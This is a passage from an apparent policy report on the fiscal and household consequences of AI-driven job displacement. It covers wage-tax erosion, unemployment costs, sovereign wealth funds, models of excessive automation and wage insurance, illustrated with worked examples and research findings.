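Here s is labour's share of income, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent. Raising that last amount would take a 95 percent tax rate.

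No government taxes wages at anywhere near the maximum, so in practice much depends on where the lost wages go. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages, and taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

| What happens | Wages | Capital income at home | Tax revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 21.0 |
| Owners at home gain what workers lose | 45 | 55 | 19.5 |
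| The same shift, and the economy grows by 32% | 59 | 73 | 25.7 |
| A foreign AI company gains what workers lose | 45 | 40 | 17.3 |

In the third row, which uses the labour share and GDP gain from Anthropic's extreme scenario, the government collects over a fifth more money than before, although revenue falls as a share of the economy. In the last row, it loses nearly a fifth of its revenue and has no growth to offset this. Barhoumi and colleagues likewise expect the problem to be worst for countries that use AI services but don't produce them. Raising company taxes may not help such a country much, because companies can move profits abroad.

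The think tank ITIF (2026) calls a collapse of the wage-tax base highly unlikely. It expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technological change, and advises governments not to redesign their taxes for a fall in wages that may never come. This is probably right if AI only displaces workers temporarily. But some changes would be sensible either way. Korinek and Lockwood recommend strengthening taxes on consumption, which raise money however people get their income. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. European governments could raise their existing value-added taxes. The United States has no national equivalent and would need years to set one up.

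### What more unemployment would cost

*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, simulates the cost of higher unemployment in OECD countries. It assumes that each additional percentage point of unemployment would cost a government what it spent on unemployment benefits per point in 2019. The table applies these figures to a ten-point rise and adds each government's debt and S&P credit rating, where AAA is the best.

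| Country | Yearly cost of benefits (% of GDP) | Government debt, 2019 (% of GDP) | Credit rating, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 2.7 | 59 | AAA |
| Belgium | 2.7 | 97 | AA |
| France | 1.8 | 98 | AA− |
| South Korea | 1.2 | 40 | AA |
| Italy | 0.9 | 134 | BBB |
| Japan | 0.7 | 236 | A+ |
| Norway | 0.7 | 41 | AAA |
| United States | 0.4 | 108 | AA+ |

We can infer little about these numbers from how ready a country is to use AI. Japan and South Korea both score 0.73 on the IMF's index, but Japan's debt is about six times as large as South Korea's relative to GDP.

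The American figure is low because American benefits are low and many unemployed people don't get them. A government like this looks resilient mainly because households bear most of the cost of unemployment. The government's costs might not stay that low, since Congress greatly expanded unemployment benefits in the pandemic.

The simulation also leaves out lost tax revenue. In the example above, wage taxes raised 15 percent of GDP. If a tenth of workers lost average-paying jobs, the government would collect about 1.5 percent of GDP less in taxes each year, nearly four times what the United States would spend on extra benefits.

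Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also ask how much growth from AI would pay for the benefits. They find that if AI adds 1 percent a year to GDP for ten years, no country's budget gets worse, even if unemployment rises by 20 percentage points. If AI adds only 0.1 percent a year, Germany's budget gets worse once unemployment has risen by about four percentage points.

These results are too optimistic because the calculation treats every extra dollar of GDP as a dollar of tax revenue. Governments in rich countries collect about 30 to 50 cents. At 40 cents, Germany would need about 13.5 percent more GDP to pay for 20 points of unemployment, and ten years of 1 percent annual growth would add only about 10.5 percent. The paper discloses its other simplifications, including using pre-pandemic data and ignoring interest on the debt. The mistake doesn't affect its ranking of countries by the cost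 of their benefits.

### Borrowing through the first years

Governments can run deficits during a shock. In the pandemic, as in ordinary recessions, tax revenue fell, spending rose, and rich countries borrowed to cover the difference. They could do the same if AI displaced many workers within a few months, which would give them time to change their taxes.

Ten more points of unemployment would cost the United States about 1.9 percent of GDP a year in benefits and lost wage taxes. Over five years, that would add 9.5 points to its debt-to-GDP ratio, before interest. In Germany, the same rise in unemployment, with the same loss of wage taxes, would add 21 points, raising debt from its 2019 level of 59 percent of GDP to 80 percent. Both countries could probably manage the added debt.

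Barhoumi and colleagues note that if investors came to expect very rapid growth from AI, interest rates could rise years before the growth and the tax revenue from it arrived. A government that owes 108 percent of GDP would eventually pay an extra 2.2 percent of GDP a year if its interest rate rose by two percentage points, which is more than the unemployment itself would cost. Interest rates at the time of the workshop did little to suggest that investors expected such growth.

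After a lasting fall in wages, borrowing only postpones the choice between new taxes and lower spending, though taxes might be easier to raise in a much richer economy. Many poorer countries can't borrow for long even during a temporary shock. Lenders charge them more, and much of their debt is in dollars, so it becomes harder to repay if export earnings fall.

### Shares as a national hedge

A state can protect itself as a household can, by owning assets that gain value when wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood list sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money in shares and other assets, among the steps to take before AI displaces workers. They describe the funds as insurance against uncertainty about where AI is heading.

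Shares can also give a small country income from foreign profits it can't tax. The Norwegian government can't tax the profits that an American AI company makes in America, but if it owns 1 percent of the company, it gets 1 percent of whatever the company pays out to shareholders.

A government needs a fund equal to its yearly shortfall divided by the share of the fund it can spend each year. In the example above, wages fell by a quarter, which would cut wage taxes from 15 to 11.25 percent of GDP. If the government can spend 3 percent of the fund each year, it needs a fund worth 125 percent of GDP to cover the missing 3.75 percent.

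Norway's oil fund is worth more than three times its GDP and holds only foreign assets, mostly shares. The government already spends about 3 percent of the fund a year, so the fund would have to grow to make up for lost wage taxes. If shares made up 70 percent of a fund worth three times GDP and AI raised their value by half, the government could spend another 3.2 percent of GDP a year at the same rate, which would replace most of the lost wage taxes. It could put the money into public services or pay it out to citizens, as Alaska does with part of its oil fund's earnings. But share prices could also fall just as unemployment rose, so the hedge works best for a government that can borrow for a few years instead of selling shares.

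Bangladesh, by contrast, scores 0.38 on the IMF's index and collects less than a tenth of its GDP in taxes. If it set aside a tenth of that revenue every year, it would take more than a decade to save 10 percent of GDP, ignoring investment returns and growth. Withdrawing 3 percent of the fund a year would then provide 0.3 percent of GDP, after years in which schools and hospitals had gone without the money. Borrowing to buy shares would be worse, because the interest could easily exceed the return. Most people work informally and pay no income tax, so Bangladesh has little wage-tax revenue to lose, but the government also has no payroll records to show which of them had lost a job. It would therefore struggle to deliver benefits even if it could afford them.

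A government can also invest in computing power, by building data centres or buying a stake in them. Unlike shares in a foreign company, this protects a country against being cut off by export restrictions, a case Cerutti and colleagues test. But it is a worse store of wealth, because chips become obsolete within a few years and their replacements also have to be imported. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that governments offer small firms shared computing facilities or publicly provided AI models. Neighbouring countries could split the cost.

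### Help from outside

The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page offers member countries analysis, policy advice and help in building their institutions. This help could be valuable to a finance ministry with nobody working on AI, but it doesn't pay for networks or benefits. The World Bank lends for digital infrastructure, on easier terms for the poorest countries. Cerutti and colleagues argue that rich countries would gain from giving poorer ones better access to AI technology and data, because faster growth there would help their own economies.

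The IMF lends mainly to countries that are already running short of foreign currency. A few countries with very strong finances, such as Chile and Mexico, have arranged credit lines in advance. A heavily indebted country that depends on call centres would probably have to wait until its export earnings had fallen, and then accept the IMF's conditions on its budget when it most needed to spend.

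## Do gaps in preparation make the disruption worse?

Households, firms and countries that can't prepare for an AI disruption will suffer more from it than those that can. A bolder claim is that their lack of preparation also makes the disruption worse for everyone else. Suppose an insurer closes an office in a small town, and half of the 100 people who lose their jobs have no savings. Their families will have a much harder year than the others. If they also cut their spending so sharply that a restaurant and a car dealer lay people off, the town might lose 110 jobs instead of 100, including some outside insurance.

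If the bolder claim is true, people with plenty of savings have a selfish reason to help people without any. The claim is also much harder to test, because no large wave of AI layoffs has happened yet. Economists must rely on models and evidence from ordinary job losses.

### Why firms may automate too fast

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate faster than is good for the economy when the workers they displace can't borrow. They reason that when firms automate an occupation, its wages fall. Workers can move to a different occupation, but this takes time because they have to wait for an opening and often go through unemployment or retraining first. Their old skills are also worth less in the new job. Their income therefore drops at first and later partly recovers.

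People who expect to earn more later have a reason to borrow now. Displaced workers mostly can't borrow, so they cut their spending in the first few years, when an extra dollar would help them most.

Firms don't take into account whether the workers affected by automation have savings. They compare its costs and gains in different years using the market interest rate, which suits people who have savings and can wait. Suppose one more automation project would lower a clerk's income by $1,000 this year and raise it by $1,050 next year. With an interest rate of 5 percent, a clerk with savings loses nothing. A clerk who has to put the $1,000 on a credit card at 25 percent owes $1,250 a year later and ends up $200 worse off. The firm goes ahead with the project because its profits are the same either way.

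This is an argument about efficiency. Other economists favour taxing robots because they think it worth giving up some output to make incomes more equal. Beraja and Zorzi weight people's gains and losses so that moving money from rich to poor doesn't in itself count as an improvement, and they still find that the government should slow automation down. In the simplest version of their model, the government can do this without making anyone worse off. It taxes automation and slows the flow of displaced workers into other occupations, which keeps wages there high enough to compensate the people already in them.

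The argument fails if workers can change occupation instantly or borrow freely. It also depends on the loss being temporary. If AI lowered wages permanently, workers would have no later recovery to borrow against, and most of the case for slowing AI would have to rest on fairness.

### How much slowing down would gain

The first version of Beraja and Zorzi's working paper (2022) estimated that slowing automation would be as good as a rise in consumption of about 4 percent. They had revised the estimate to 0.20 percent in their slides by March 2023, and the published paper gives the same figure. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, the revision reduces the gain from about $2,000 a year to $100.

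The published gain is also an average of winners and losers, because the full model leaves out the second policy that compensated other workers.

| | Standard case | Households hold less cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +0.91% |
| Other workers | −0.19% | −0.22% |
| People who start work later | −0.08% | −0.11% |
| Overall | +0.20% | +0.24% |

The last column is the closest the paper comes to testing whether gaps in preparation make things worse. In it, households' cash holdings are cut from 50 to 35 percent of GDP, and the gain from slowing down rises by a fifth. Unregulated automation therefore does somewhat more damage when people have smaller savings, as the argument predicts.

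To get these gains, the government would tax firms' investment in automation at about 5 percent, raise the rate to about 7 percent over a decade, and then lower it to zero by about year 25. With the tax, automation would take 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16.

In the summary of their working paper, Beraja and Zorzi said that slowing automation still achieved important gains when the government ran generous social insurance. In that version, giving each displaced worker $10,000 did less good than slowing automation, particularly when the government didn't value equality for its own sake. They left the claim about social insurance out of the published paper's summary. The published model does include unemployment benefits worth 40 percent of previous pay, so the 0.20 percent comes on top of those. Beraja and Zorzi also calculate that a government would have to pay the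 average displaced worker $19,116 in wage supplements to match what the tax does for them. That is less than four months of average pay in the model, but more than half the workforce would qualify. The total would be about $1.1 trillion, roughly 40 times what Congress would spend on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, if it continued the 2022 budget indefinitely.

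These figures come from the automation of routine work since 1980, which may be a poor guide to AI. Consumption in the model rises by only 5.3 percent over the first 40 years, so delay sacrifices very little consumption. If AI raised output by a third within a few years, delay would sacrifice far more. But Beraja and Zorzi also found that slowing automation brings larger gains when the wages of automated and other workers diverge faster than they did historically, which AI could easily cause. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

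### Ten firms and their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes an argument that doesn't depend on borrowing. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose ten similar firms sell to the same customers, and each can save $10,000 a year by replacing a worker who earns $50,000 with AI that costs $40,000. One firm does so. The worker used to spend $40,000 a year on what the ten firms sell, and now spends nothing. Each firm loses $4,000 in sales, so the firm that replaced the worker is $6,000 better off. The other nine lose a total of $36,000, leaving the sector $30,000 worse off.

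All ten firms have the same choice, and the table shows what happens to one of them.

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine each replace one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$36,000 |
| This firm replaces its worker | +$6,000 | −$30,000 |

Each firm is $6,000 better off if it replaces its worker, whatever the others do. So all ten do it, and each loses $30,000. Agreeing not to replace workers wouldn't help, because every firm would still gain by breaking the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to save in Maresca's model.

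In this example, competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole $40,000 loss in sales, so it would keep the worker. With four firms, a firm that replaces a worker loses $10,000 in sales, as much as it saves, so firms start replacing workers only when there are more than four of them.

### What savings change

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the spending that each replaced worker takes out of the market as:

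lost spending = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the worker's pay, λ (lambda) is the fraction of that pay the worker spends in the sector, and η (eta) is the fraction of lost pay that a new job, benefits or something else replaces. In the example, w is $50,000, λ is 0.8 and η is zero. Savings have the same effect on shops as replacement income for as long as they last.

| Lost pay replaced | Spending lost | Gain to a firm that replaces a worker | Result for all ten firms |
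| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $40,000 | $6,000 | −$30,000 |
| 25% | $30,000 | $7,000 | −$20,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $8,000 | −$10,000 |
| 75% | $10,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | $10,000 | +$10,000 |

When workers are better prepared, each layoff does less harm to the sector, but the third column shows that firms automate more, because a firm keeps more of what it saves by automating when its former workers go on buying. So in this model, a lack of savings makes the same amount of automation more costly for everyone, but it doesn't cause more automation.

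A rough calculation shows how much a worker's three-month emergency fund might be worth to other people. Suppose each replaced worker is unemployed for a year and gets half of previous pay for the first 26 weeks. The benefit replaces a quarter of the year's pay and keeps $10,000 of spending in the sector, and a three-month fund keeps another $10,000. The ten firms then lose $10,000 per worker with a fund and $20,000 per worker without one. If 55 percent of the workers have a fund, as in the Federal Reserve's survey, the average loss is $14,500. Giving a fund to the other 45 percent would cut the sector's loss by almost a third. Part of that loss would only be postponed, because people who have emptied their savings will spend less after they find work while they rebuild them.

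### What the layoff trap leaves out

The basic model assumes that firms' owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this and find that owners' spending helps but can't remove the problem when the lost sales are larger than the saving. In the example, replacing a worker brings owners $10,000 and costs the sector $40,000 in sales, so owners couldn't make up the loss even if they spent the whole saving. But the model doesn't include how the $40,000 that each firm now pays for its AI is spent. Much of the lost demand comes back if the AI company's staff and suppliers spend that money in the same economy, but little does if they are in another country.

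The example also depends on AI being fairly expensive. If it cost $5,000 per job, firms would save $45,000 on each layoff, more than the $40,000 in lost sales, so the sector would gain. With adjustment costs, firms could still automate more than they would if they decided together. The workers would lose their pay in either case.

The model also assumes that every firm keeps producing the same amount and that the price falls until customers buy all of it. Other people therefore buy, for less money, the goods that displaced workers can no longer afford. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count firms' profits and workers' pay but not this gain to the remaining customers, although they acknowledge that their measure understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output. In reality, prices fall slowly, and firms that can't sell their products tend to cut production and staff. That would make a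 slump worse than in the model, unless the central bank managed to revive spending with lower interest rates.

New jobs could make the layoff trap disappear. If displaced workers soon earned as much as before, η would be 1 and nobody would lose any sales. If they earned more, firms would automate too little. In past episodes, displaced workers have generally ended up earning less, but AI might also lead firms to expand. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market with 25 firms and 300 people, in which AI workers apply for the same jobs as humans. AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when lower prices attract few extra customers, but hardly changes it when they attract many, because firms grow. Fofanah chose the numbers for illustration, and the simulation leaves out the effect that drives the trap, since its customers spend just as much when their neighbours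 are out of work.

Differences in skills may matter more than differences in savings. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy where prices adjust freely and demand never falls short, and finds that automation can still make people poorer on average. In a deliberately harsh scenario, total consumption falls to 49 percent of its level without automation if AI makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move to higher skill levels. With the same amount of automation, it falls only to 93 percent if AI helps them do so. In a more favourable scenario, total consumption rises by 18 percent, but low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17 percent less. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios. But nobody has measured how AI affects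 movement between skill levels, so the 49 and 93 percent figures both depend on assumptions about that effect.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They would expect this pattern to appear first in fields with many competing firms, such as customer support, rather than among the technology giants. They acknowledge that there haven't been enough layoffs to detect it.

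### How far spending falls after a job loss

Real households cut their spending less than the worker in the example. The Danish households that Manning and Aguirre describe cut spending by about 30 cents for each dollar of income they lost. If the replaced worker did the same, spending would fall by $15,000, and the ten firms would lose $5,000 between them instead of $30,000.

Savings explain much of the difference. Bank balances covered another 50 cents of each dollar that the Danish households lost. Without that money, and with nothing in its place, they would have had to cut spending by about 80 cents per dollar lost. At that rate, the ten firms would lose $30,000, as in the original example. That estimate is probably too high, because people without savings borrow from relatives or take the first job they can find. Still, it suggests that households without savings could cut local spending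 by up to 2.7 times as much as those with savings.

Americans get less help from the state, and they cut their spending most when it ends. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied the bank accounts of people receiving unemployment benefits. Spending fell by about 6 percent when the benefits started, declined slowly after that, and dropped by more than 10 percent when they ran out. People knew roughly when the benefits would end, but few had saved enough to avoid the drop. Beraja and Zorzi cite studies that fit this pattern, in which people who lose their jobs try to borrow, but many can't borrow enough to keep up their spending.

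The best evidence that one household's cutbacks put other people out of work comes from the American housing crash. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that counties where households lost more housing wealth also lost more jobs in restaurants, shops and other businesses that depend on local customers. Those households had lost wealth rather than wages, and many were deep in debt. But the waiters and shop assistants who were laid off weren't at fault, and their own savings couldn't have prevented the layoffs.

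### Cutting back before any layoffs

People who fear a layoff may cut their spending while they still have a job. Because many more people fear a layoff than go through one, small cutbacks can add up. If two households in a town lose their jobs and each spends $15,000 less over the year, local businesses lose $30,000 in sales. They lose just as much if ten households that still have their jobs each save an extra $250 a month.

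This could lower demand before AI displaced anyone, and firms might respond to the weak sales with layoffs unrelated to AI's abilities. Preparing late also does more damage than preparing early. The household that takes home $4,200 a month and saves $200 of it needs five years to build a three-month fund. If it panicked and tried to build the fund in one year, it would have to save $1,000 a month by cutting its spending by a fifth. Millions of households doing that at once would cause a recession, unless lower interest rates persuaded other people and firms to borrow and spend the money.

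There is no good evidence that this is happening. Danish people who expect to lose their jobs hold more savings, but in the Boston Fed's surveys, workers who feared losing their job to AI were more likely than others to expect to save less. Many of the people with the least to fall back on have no spending left to cut, so the cutbacks would have to come mainly from households in the middle.

### The people AI reaches first have more savings

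Beraja and Zorzi point out the main weakness in applying their argument to language models. Industrial robots, automated cashiers and self-driving vehicles tend to displace people on low or middle incomes, who often spend everything they earn. AI that works with language tends to affect skilled people on higher incomes, who can borrow more easily. In their model, about a third of workers have no financial cushion. If the displaced workers were mostly lawyers and analysts, the gain from slowing automation would presumably be smaller than 0.20 percent.

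Manning and Aguirre's data support this, since most workers who are highly exposed to AI have above-median capacity to adjust. The 6.1 million workers in vulnerable occupations are a minority, though losing those jobs would still seriously hurt many families and the businesses they buy from. This evidence suggests that a wave of office layoffs would hurt the unprepared but do little extra harm to anyone else if most people found similar work within a few months.

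### When savings are not enough

That reply depends on people finding work before their savings run out, and well-paid people may have less time than they think. Unemployment benefits in the United States are capped, so they replace a smaller fraction of a large salary. A household that spends $9,000 a month and has $27,000 saved would run out of savings in less than four months if its only earner lost a job and got a capped benefit of $2,000 a month. A household that spends $4,000 a month, also with three months' spending saved, would last about six months if the benefit replaced half its take-home pay. If firms eliminate similar jobs at the same time, finding another could easily take a year.

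The richer household could make its savings last six months by spending $2,500 a month less. But mortgages, car loans, insurance and childcare are hard to cut quickly. If those come to $5,000, the whole $2,500 has to come out of the other $4,000, which the family spends on restaurants, clothes, travel and repairs. That is a cut of more than 60 percent. Well-paid workers have more savings, but once those run out, each of them cuts spending at other businesses by much more than a low-paid worker does.

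Owning a home protects a family from job loss less than it seems to. A family that has lost its salary will struggle to get a bigger mortgage, and selling takes months. If many office workers in the same suburb have to sell at the same time, prices will fall for all of them. The Federal Reserve's survey also found that many well-paid families don't have enough savings to cover three months of expenses.

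The reply also weakens if AI automates physical work. If robots or self-driving vehicles could replace many of the 30 million Americans whose occupations combine low capacity to adjust with little exposure to language models, the displaced workers would look much more like those in Beraja and Zorzi's model. These workers could lose their jobs sooner, even if AI can't do any of their tasks, if laid-off professionals stop eating out and hiring cleaners, as happened in the counties that Mian and Sufi studied.

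### Taxing or slowing automation

The two models imply very different taxes. Beraja and Zorzi would temporarily add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of investing in automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax a firm, for each job it automates, by the amount of sales its competitors lose. In the ten-firm example, that tax is $36,000, almost as much as the AI itself costs, but it would be $13,500 if workers cut their spending as little as the Danish households did. The right rate depends so heavily on how displaced workers behave that a government setting it in 2026 would mostly be guessing.

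Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits would not slow firms' replacement of workers, because a firm that keeps 70 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. An unconditional basic income would not slow it either, because it raises spending by the same amount however many workers a firm replaces. Money that goes specifically to displaced workers and retraining that gets them into well-paid jobs both reduce the loss in spending.

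An automation tax has to define automation. Tax officials can recognise a self-checkout till, but they would find it hard to tell whether a company bought an AI subscription to replace its clerks or to help them. Taxing both uses would discourage the helpful one. Firms could also move the work to countries without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that governments might need to coordinate or charge a levy at the border, as some do for carbon. Taxes on adoption would not help a country like the Philippines, where the jobs at risk depend on decisions by foreign customers.

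A more practical first step is to stop encouraging automation. Many tax codes subsidise investment in equipment and software. Beraja and Zorzi conclude only that governments should reduce such subsidies while workers adjust, which need not mean a net tax. South Korea has already cut its tax credit for automation. Beraja and Zorzi also suggest that firms could pay severance, or higher payroll taxes, when they lay people off because of automation. This would target layoffs directly without penalising AI that helps workers do their existing jobs.

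Slowing automation has drawbacks that neither model includes, such as a longer wait for better medicines, but it also gives people time to prepare. Beraja and Zorzi's tax would delay the halfway point of automation by six years. In that time, the household that saves $200 a month could put aside $14,400, more than its whole three-month fund. A household with nothing left at the end of the month would be no better prepared after six years.

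## What would insurance for displaced workers cover and cost?

Insurance can protect a family that has too little left each month to build an emergency fund. A household that saves $200 a month needs five years to put aside $12,000. Suppose thousands of similar households pool their risk, and one in 20 loses its income each year and needs $12,000. Each household then pays $600 a year, or $50 a month, and is covered from the start.

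The pool works because most members are earning while a few collect benefits. If half the members lost their jobs to AI in one year, the premium would have to be $6,000, as much as the household saves in two and a half years. Only a government could cover a loss that large, by borrowing or by taxing whoever had gained from AI.

### Why the cover has to come first

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) gives two likely reasons why private insurers don't sell wage insurance. Workers can't pledge their future earnings as collateral, and they know better than insurers how safe their jobs are. Those who expect a layoff are the most eager to buy, which raises premiums and drives away people with safe jobs. A compulsory public scheme avoids the second problem because people with safe jobs can't opt out.

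A scheme also has to start before people know who will lose. Suppose 100 office workers know that five of them will each lose $12,000, but not which five. Paying $600 each for full cover is a good deal for all of them. Once it becomes clear that the five are the payroll clerks, an insurer would charge each clerk the full $12,000, and the other 95 would have no reason to contribute except generosity. People can already partly predict who will lose work to AI, since anyone can look up which occupations Manning and Aguirre class as vulnerable.

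The economist Robin Hanson makes the same point about timing on his blog Overcoming Bias. He suggests insuring against a single event that everyone can measure, such as labour force participation falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years. Such insurance would avoid arguments about individual claims but would pay nothing to a clerk who lost their job while most other people kept theirs.

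### What American workers have now

American unemployment insurance typically pays half of previous wages for up to 26 weeks, and states fund it through payroll taxes on employers. It therefore mainly serves employees who lose a job through no fault of their own and have about a year of recent earnings.

These rules exclude millions of people. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, counts about 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, including independent contractors, in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Many part-time workers earn too little to qualify. The rules also exclude new graduates and almost everyone returning to work after illness, prison or caring for a relative.

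During the pandemic, Congress temporarily extended benefits to the self-employed and gig workers. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88 percent nationally, but it was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida. Equitable Growth attributes much of Florida's low figure to how soon its benefits ran out. More than 20 percent of the state's claimants used up their benefits in 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally.

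Denmark provides much stronger cover. Its unemployment insurance funds pay up to 90 percent of previous wages for up to two years, capped at roughly $3,000 a month. Self-employed people can join, and new graduates who join promptly can receive benefits at a lower rate. People who fear a layoff are more likely to join, but the state pays much of the cost, which keeps fees low enough to attract people with safer jobs.

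Many Danish funds have links to trade unions. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that American unions also run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to help them recruit members. That would be a big job, since just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

### Paying part of the gap in wages

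Critics usually object that longer or larger benefits make people look less hard for work. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, replies that research generally finds limited effects on work. An effect as large as the Austrian severance payment's would lengthen a typical 26-week job search by about three weeks, a real delay but not one that would idle millions. If Pellegrini is right that longer benefits make workers more willing to change jobs, they may also help people who never claim them.

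Wage insurance reverses the incentive, because it pays people only after they return to work. If the new job pays less than the old one, the government makes up part of the difference:

pay including insurance = new wage + ½ × (old wage − new wage)

A clerk who used to earn $800 a week and takes a job at $640 receives a total of $720 a week. Turning down the offer now means giving up $720 instead of $640, so the clerk has more reason to look for such jobs and accept them.

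The United States ran a scheme like this as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which otherwise paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. It paid half of their lost wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total, and only if their new job paid $50,000 a year or less.

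Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people on either side of the age limit. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To separate this effect from that of wage insurance, the economists used workers whose firms had been refused trade assistance. Those workers faced the same change in disability rules at 50 but could not get wage insurance.

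Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than similar workers just too young to qualify. This gap had closed by the fourth year. Over the four years, the younger workers earned $68,630 and the eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments.

The gain came almost entirely from workers returning to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry or relocate, although supporters had hoped wage insurance would help people move into growing industries. They didn't end up in noticeably worse jobs either. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so returning early may have made up for being less choosy about jobs.

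The programme more than paid for itself through extra taxes and savings on unemployment benefits. Recipients got about $5,600 each on average, and many eligible workers claimed nothing. Earnings rose by an average of $18,000 across everyone eligible.

This is some of the strongest evidence for any policy to help displaced workers, though it comes from a small programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so they could get jobs sooner without noticeably affecting anyone else's chances. If millions had the same incentive, many would compete for the same openings, and employers might offer lower wages. The study also provides little evidence about people in their twenties or thirties, who have more time to retrain. The effects were similar in areas of high and low unemployment and at every level of education, which is mildly encouraging for workers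 displaced by AI.

Small design choices can keep many workers out of a scheme like this. A Canadian trial covered 75 percent of lost wages but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. In the American programme, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job, and hardly anyone took part.

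### What one clerk would get, and what it would cost

In late 2026, Robert Litan, an economist who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a costed scheme for workers displaced by AI. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, which he wrote with Brainard and Warren in 2005, gives an idea of the sums involved. It proposed wage insurance for all permanently displaced full-time workers, whatever the cause of their displacement, which would have paid half of their lost earnings for two years, up to $10,000 a year.

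The table applies those terms to the clerk who earned $800 a week. In the first column, the clerk is out of work for six months and then takes the job at $640. In the second, the clerk finds no work. Both columns cover two and a half years, and all amounts are before tax.

| | New job after six months | No new job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages lost | $37,440 | $104,000 |
| $275 a week for 12 weeks, as Florida has paid | $3,300 | $3,300 |
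| Half pay for 26 weeks, as in a typical state | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Half pay for 26 weeks, plus the 2005 wage insurance | $18,720 | $10,400 |
| Half pay for 52 weeks | $10,400 | $20,800 |
| 90 percent of pay for up to two years, as in Denmark | $18,720 | $74,880 |

Wage insurance raises the clerk's compensation from 28 to 50 percent of the lost wages, as much as the Danish system pays, but only if the clerk finds a job.

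Brainard and colleagues put the cost of their plan at $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. Prices have risen by around 70 percent since 2005, so that would be about $6 billion in 2026. If AI displaced one worker in 11 (the Goldman Sachs estimate) evenly over ten years, about 1.5 million people would be displaced each year. If they all found new jobs with the same pay cut as the clerk, wage insurance would cost a further $12 billion a year, or about $75 per American worker. By comparison, an extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefit at $400 a week would cost $10.4 billion for a million people.

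### Proving that AI did it

Some proposals would insure only people who lose their jobs to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*, for example, calls for AI Displacement Insurance that would provide income and retraining. Someone would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Even a company that dismisses 40 people in a slump, after a year of using AI to do part of their work, may not know how many of those layoffs AI caused.

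Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same difficulty. Congress created it in 1962 for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved none of the first 26 applications, and that the first workers qualified only in November 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974. Officials approved 81 percent of applications in 1980, but fewer than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Some investigators were also far more likely than others to approve applications from the same industry.

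The programme did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Those who qualified often waited months or years. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

It is harder to say whether the training helped participants. An official evaluation published in 2012 estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, mainly because people gave up earnings while they studied. Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose cases went to lenient or strict investigators. He found that retraining raised earnings by $50,000 over ten years, while workers lost about $10,000 of income during the course. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because who got help depended largely on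 chance, and ten years is long enough for a course to pay off. The official evaluation covered four years, which included the Great Recession.

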